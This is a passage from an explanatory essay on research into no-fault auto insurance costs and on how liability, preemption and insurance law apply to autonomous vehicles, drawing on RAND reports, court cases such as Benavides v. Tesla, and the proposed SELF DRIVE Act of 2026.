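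Carroll had spent years before the study estimating how much no-fault could save. Carroll and Abrahamse (1996), in *The Effects of a Proposed No-Fault Plan*, forecast that a plan for California would reduce average premiums by 11 to 29 percent. In 2001 they estimated that a "choice" plan could make insurance much cheaper for drivers who chose to give up claims for pain and suffering. This was part of the work that Consumer Watchdog attacked.

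The 2010 results do not refute those forecasts, which concerned particular plans, but they show a risk in any estimate based on past claims. Such an estimate holds only if patients, doctors and insurers keep behaving much as before. In his 2007 article, Anderson had warned of the same problem in court, where the answer depends on what one takes as given.

### Cost shifting and later evidence

Anderson and colleagues did not measure how much no-fault shifts costs among car insurers, health insurers and medical providers. This matters a great deal for the 73 percent figure, because if a health insurer pays for a broken leg in a tort state and a car insurer pays for it in a no-fault state, no-fault looks more expensive even though the treatment costs the same. Anderson also said that researchers still needed to learn exactly why medical costs had grown so much and whether states' attempts to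 control them had worked.

Colorado dropped no-fault in 2003. Hospitals, doctors and ambulance companies claimed that the change was costing the state's hospitals more than $80 million a year (Insurance Journal, 2005). The estimate came from groups that had lost revenue, but it is evidence that some of the savings to drivers were losses to medical providers.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?*, Heaton and Helland (2019) studied Colorado patients as they moved from car insurance to ordinary health insurance. The use of medical procedures rose by 5 to 10 percent and billed charges by 5 percent, with no improvement in survival. Treatment should have fallen if generous car insurance had been driving it up, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that no-fault coverage by itself leads to more care. Total spending could still have dropped, because bills often differ from what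 insurers pay. The finding has less bearing on the part of the 2010 explanation that rests on higher prices.

Later evidence on what drivers pay supports the 2010 study more clearly. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) uses a national survey of household spending to compare states that changed their laws with states that did not. Repealing no-fault reduced spending on car insurance by 12 percent, though it did not measurably increase the share of people with insurance. Like the 2010 figures, this estimate leaves out any costs that moved to health insurers.

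No-fault insurance may also have benefits that cost comparisons leave out. Northwestern University's *Crash victims 70% less likely to be transferred between hospitals* (2026) describes a study of 6,500 Medicare patients with severe crash injuries. Hospitals in no-fault states transferred 2.3 percent of these patients, compared with 8.1 percent in other states. The researchers suggested that guaranteed payment encourages hospitals to keep such patients, which can save time when treatment is urgent. The study shows only an association, and trauma care in no-fault states may differ in other ways.

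Michigan has tried to keep no-fault and control its cost. It was the only state to require unlimited medical coverage. Heaton (2010) estimated in *Reducing Michigan Auto Insurance Rates* that the average injury claim there cost 57 percent more than elsewhere. The average premium in 2007 was $928, compared with $795 in the rest of the country. Heaton suggested letting drivers choose their level of coverage or setting fees for medical care.

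In May 2019 Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a major reform that addresses the high prices directly by capping what hospitals can charge for treating crash patients at 250 percent of what Medicare pays. Michigan Public (2021) reported that hospitals were still unsure how much they would lose under the cap, and that providers outside hospitals were in a far worse position.

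## How the liability research led to autonomous vehicle policy

Anderson began writing about self-driving cars before he had finished the no-fault study. *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Kalra, Anderson and Wachs, 2009) examined whether ordinary accident law would delay cars that do some of the driving. His coauthors were Nidhi Kalra, a roboticist, and Martin Wachs, a scholar of transportation planning. The ICJ ran the project jointly with RAND's environment, energy and economic development program, as part of a University of California program on advanced highways. The report cites both the no-fault study, then unpublished, and Anderson's 2007 article on the negligence formula.

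In 2014 RAND published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers* (the Guide). Its preface lists the 2009 report and the no-fault study as RAND's recent research on the subject, and its liability chapter cites the 2007 article several times. In the acknowledgments, Anderson credited Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* for his interest in traffic safety.

Anderson led the project. His co-authors were Kalra; Karlyn Stanley, a lawyer; Paul Sorensen, a transportation researcher; Constantine Samaras, an engineer who studies energy; and Oluwatobi Oluwatola, then a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school. The team interviewed 30 people from carmakers, insurers, technology companies and government. RAND paid for the work with donations and fees from its client research. It published a revised edition, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2016), two years after the first.

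### Levels of automation

Responsibility for a crash depends partly on how much of the driving the car was doing. In a TalksOnLaw interview released as a podcast in August 2022, Anderson used the scale of driving automation created by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drive |
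| 1 | Handles one task, such as keeping its distance from the car ahead | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | Take over at short notice |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as one city | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

The Guide has a similar federal scale that stops at Level 4, full self-driving. Anderson told TalksOnLaw that he was wary of Level 3, because people are bad at monitoring something that is dull nearly all the time and then suddenly requires a life-or-death decision. Google's engineers came to rely completely on its test cars after the company specifically warned them not to.

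### From the driver to the manufacturer

Drivers now bear most of the legal responsibility for crashes, and every state except New Hampshire requires them to carry insurance or something close to it. Since human error causes most crashes, a car that takes over some of the driving should crash less often and cost less to insure. Kalra and colleagues expected this to encourage drivers and insurers to adopt the technology.

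When such a car crashes, however, there may be no careless driver to sue, so the victim will turn to the manufacturer. A carmaker that foresees this may hold the technology back, or add the expected damages to the price so that fewer people buy it. Either way, people will be hurt in crashes that the technology could have prevented.

Air bags are the main precedent. According to Stanley (2016), in *Road Vehicle Automation*, inventors first patented them in the 1950s, but the federal government did not require them until the 1990s. Carmakers resisted them partly because they feared that responsibility for injuries would shift from drivers to them.

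Anderson and his co-authors also gave a good reason to doubt that liability would be a serious obstacle. If manufacturers pay for more crashes, drivers will pay less for insurance, and manufacturers can raise prices by roughly what buyers save. Americans spent about $157 billion on car insurance in 2009, so the potential savings are large. But a product-liability suit is slower and more expensive than an ordinary crash claim, so the same injury could cost more to resolve once a manufacturer is the defendant. The Guide concluded that liability concerns did not clearly justify any government intervention.

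### Defects and the 70 percent problem

Product liability is the law on when a manufacturer or seller must pay for harm caused by a defective product. Courts recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cable that a worker accidentally cut.
- A design defect is a fault in the design itself. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
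- Failure to warn means that the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

Anderson and his co-authors expected few disputes about manufacturing defects and many about design and warnings. Some courts judge a design by what ordinary consumers expect, which is risky for carmakers if buyers overestimate what a car can do. Many others use a cost-benefit test and must then decide which costs and benefits to count, a problem from Anderson's 2007 article.

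Both the 2009 report and the Guide illustrate this with a crash-prevention system that works 70 percent of the time. Its maker could have raised that to 90 percent with more time and effort. Someone is then hurt in a crash that the better version would have prevented.

As an invented example, suppose a group of cars would have 1,000 crashes a year without the system, each costing $50,000. The system costs $10 million a year, and the improvement would add $4 million.

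| Comparison the court makes | Crashes prevented | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 percent system against no system | 700 | $35 million | $10 million | Manufacturer wins |
| The 90 percent system against the 70 percent system | 200 | $10 million | $4 million | Manufacturer pays |

If the court counts every crash that the system prevents, carmakers can install it without legal risk. But the manufacturer would win the lawsuit with or without the improvement, so it has no legal reason to spend the extra $4 million, and 200 preventable crashes happen every year. If the court considers only the missing improvement, the manufacturer has to pay. A carmaker that expects this may sell cars without the system and leave drivers to face the lawsuits, in which case the 700 crashes happen as well.

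Delay also matters. If the manufacturer waits two years to finish the better version, 1,400 crashes will happen that the weaker one would have prevented. The better version prevents only 200 more crashes a year than the weaker one, so it would need seven years on the road to make up for the wait. Selling the weaker version now would prevent those 1,400 crashes, and the manufacturer could improve it later, as carmakers can increasingly do by updating software remotely.

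The Guide does not offer a rule for such cases. Its guiding principle is that policymakers should permit and encourage the technology once it is better than the average human driver. This principle helps policymakers decide whether to allow a system on the road, but both versions in the example would meet it.

The Guide is less convincing in another example, automatic braking that works 80 percent of the time. It suggests that people hurt in the remaining crashes could plausibly claim a manufacturing defect because the product did not work as designed. But a brake that matches its specification has no manufacturing defect, even if engineers knew it would sometimes fail. The victims would probably have to prove a design defect, which is harder where courts require evidence of a reasonable alternative design.

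### Preemption

Congress could instead protect manufacturers through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, including state tort claims. It has already limited liability for nuclear power, childhood vaccines and small aircraft more than 18 years old.

Anderson has become more cautious about federal preemption of state claims. In 2009, Kalra and colleagues suggested that Congress consider preempting conflicting state claims if it also created a comprehensive system of federal regulation. One set of rules might bring the technology to market sooner, but safety would depend on a single regulator and injured people would lose access to the courts. Kalra and colleagues expected courts to follow *Geier v. American Honda*, a 2000 case in which the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing air bag. The Court held that the suit conflicted with the objectives of a federal rule that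 had required air bags or similar restraints in only some cars of that model year.

By 2014 the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments in cases about a drug label and a minivan's seat belts. The Guide says it is "not clear" that suspending ordinary tort law would be justified. It also warns that federal standards would soon be outdated, and a government official told the researchers that such standards were like "the elephant sitting on the mouse running a race".

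In the TalksOnLaw interview, Anderson said that preemption would bring clarity but would also stop state courts from developing the law, so regulators had "better be pretty sure" they were right. He described federal policy up to then as largely hands-off. This probably explains much of the change in his view, since the 2009 suggestion depended on federal rules that did not yet exist. He also wrote the two earlier statements with co-authors, whose opinions they may partly reflect.

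### No-fault insurance again

Anderson's view of no-fault insurance for automated cars has changed too. In 2009 and 2014, he and his co-authors wrote that no-fault might become more attractive because there might no longer be a careless driver to identify after a crash. The Guide adds that no-fault could spare manufacturers some liability but might be politically unrealistic.

By 2022 Anderson was worried about incentives. He told TalksOnLaw that buyers have less reason to choose a safer automated car if insurance premiums do not depend on at-fault crashes.

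This objection is only partly right. A no-fault insurer still saves money when its customer's car crashes less often, so it can charge less for a safer model. But the premium leaves out much of the harm to people in other cars, because their own insurers pay for their injuries. A buyer would therefore save much more on premiums by choosing a car that protects its occupants than by choosing one that avoids hitting others.

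### Why the change may be slow

Anderson told TalksOnLaw that each of the usual purposes of tort law (deterring carelessness, righting wrongs and compensating victims) supports moving liability to manufacturers or software developers. They are probably also what Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoiders, the parties that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. A carmaker can judge whether one company's driving software is safer than another's, which a car buyer cannot do, and it can require its software supplier to cover any losses.

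Anderson's doubts came from how people settle claims in practice. After law school he had a minor collision and called his insurer, ready to question witnesses and subpoena traffic light records. The adjuster offered him a check for the $200 in damage. Insurers resolve most crashes this way, and when they disagree they use arbitration. Carmakers and AI companies have no adjusters and rarely take part in ordinary claims. Lawmakers could also leave responsibility with the car's owner, as ship captains have traditionally answered for their vessels even when they did nothing wrong.

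The lack of adjusters may be less of an obstacle than Anderson suggested. A car insurer could pay the victim as it does now and then recover the money from the manufacturer. Britain adopted a version of this arrangement in a 2018 law.

*Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) described other practical problems, drawn from a workshop that the ICJ held in San Francisco in July 2017. Insurers needed data from automated cars to set prices, and carmakers were likely to hesitate to admit fault because they had brands to protect. In California, Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires insurers to base premiums mainly on the driver's safety record, mileage and experience, which makes little sense for a car without a driver.

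Applying the Guide's principle requires someone to decide whether an automated car is safe enough, and Anderson also worked on how to tell. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), a RAND report for Uber that he wrote with Laura Fraade-Blanar, Marjory Blumenthal and Kalra, argued that crash counts alone are not enough while few such cars are on the road. It proposed also measuring how well a car avoids creating hazards and responds to those that others create. Uber was then developing automated cars, so it had an interest in how regulators would judge them.

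### Two other approaches

John Villasenor, an engineering professor, argued in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution that existing product-liability law could handle driverless cars. He noted that courts had adapted it to many earlier technologies, and he advised Congress not to preempt state tort claims. The Guide recommends a similar policy for now, though Anderson and his co-authors worried more that liability would delay useful technology.

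Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin thought a new system would be necessary. In a 2019 *Virginia Law Review* article, they proposed that once highly automated vehicles are common, manufacturers should pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, whether or not anyone proves a defect. A fund financed by the manufacturers would pay victims and replace lawsuits over those injuries.

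Their approach would avoid the choice in the 70 percent example, although they designed it for more advanced vehicles. With the figures above, the maker of the 70 percent system would pay $15 million a year for the 300 remaining crashes. The company would have a strong reason to spend $4 million on the improvement, because doing so would reduce those payments to $5 million. This works only if each manufacturer's payments reflect its own safety record. It also does not remove the original worry about delay, because a manufacturer would owe more if it automated its cars than if people kept driving them and taking the blame for crashes.

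### What has happened since

In 2022 Anderson expected companies to run many automated vehicles as fleets, and this is mainly how driverless cars have reached the public so far. According to an update TalksOnLaw later published with his interview, Waymo provides about half a million paid robotaxi rides a week in more than ten US cities. Waymo both develops the software and operates the service, so an injured cyclist has an obvious company to sue. In this part of the market, responsibility has largely moved away from individual drivers without a new liability system.

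Waymo has expanded without a federal limit on its liability, which is evidence against the concern that lawsuits would keep autonomous vehicles off the road entirely. Lawsuits may still have slowed the technology, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, can absorb damages that would ruin a smaller firm.

The insurance data so far support the prediction of fewer crashes. The same update cites a study by Swiss Re, a reinsurer, covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars. The cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo took part in the study, which is a reason for some caution, but claims are a useful measure because people outside the company file them. The results are weaker evidence about automated cars that people own and maintain themselves.

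For cars that share control with a driver, the most important case so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. A driver using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, looked down for a dropped phone, and the car was in a fatal crash. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for design defect and failure to warn. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict. Tesla blames the driver and appealed.

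Kalra and colleagues had predicted this kind of dispute in 2009. They expected lawsuits over drivers who rely too much on assistance systems and over how carmakers monitor drivers' attention, and they advised companies not to create false expectations. But they did not expect such claims to do much to hold back most driver-assistance systems, partly because a human was still behind the wheel. That view may prove too optimistic if the Tesla award survives the appeal.

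Regulators have also had more influence than the early focus on lawsuits would suggest. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise paid federal penalties for incomplete and false crash reports, and GM then closed the robotaxi business.

Tort law is poorly suited to some of the newer complaints. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reported that traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage had drawn public scrutiny to self-driving cars in the city. A stalled robotaxi may delay hundreds of people by a few minutes each, which is too little for any of them to sue over. That month the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at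 Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Congress is now considering preemption in the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which would set national rules for automated vehicles and override conflicting state rules. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the bill would cover automation Levels 3 to 5 and be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of such vehicles. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

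A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, though she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. In June, Congress Docket (2026), an unofficial bill tracker, listed no further action. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

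Overriding a state's permit rules would not necessarily stop an injured person from suing a manufacturer under that state's tort law. Anderson's warning about preemption applies most directly to such lawsuits. Even a federal law that mentions only regulations could leave courts to decide, as they did in *Geier*, whether a particular lawsuit conflicts with it.
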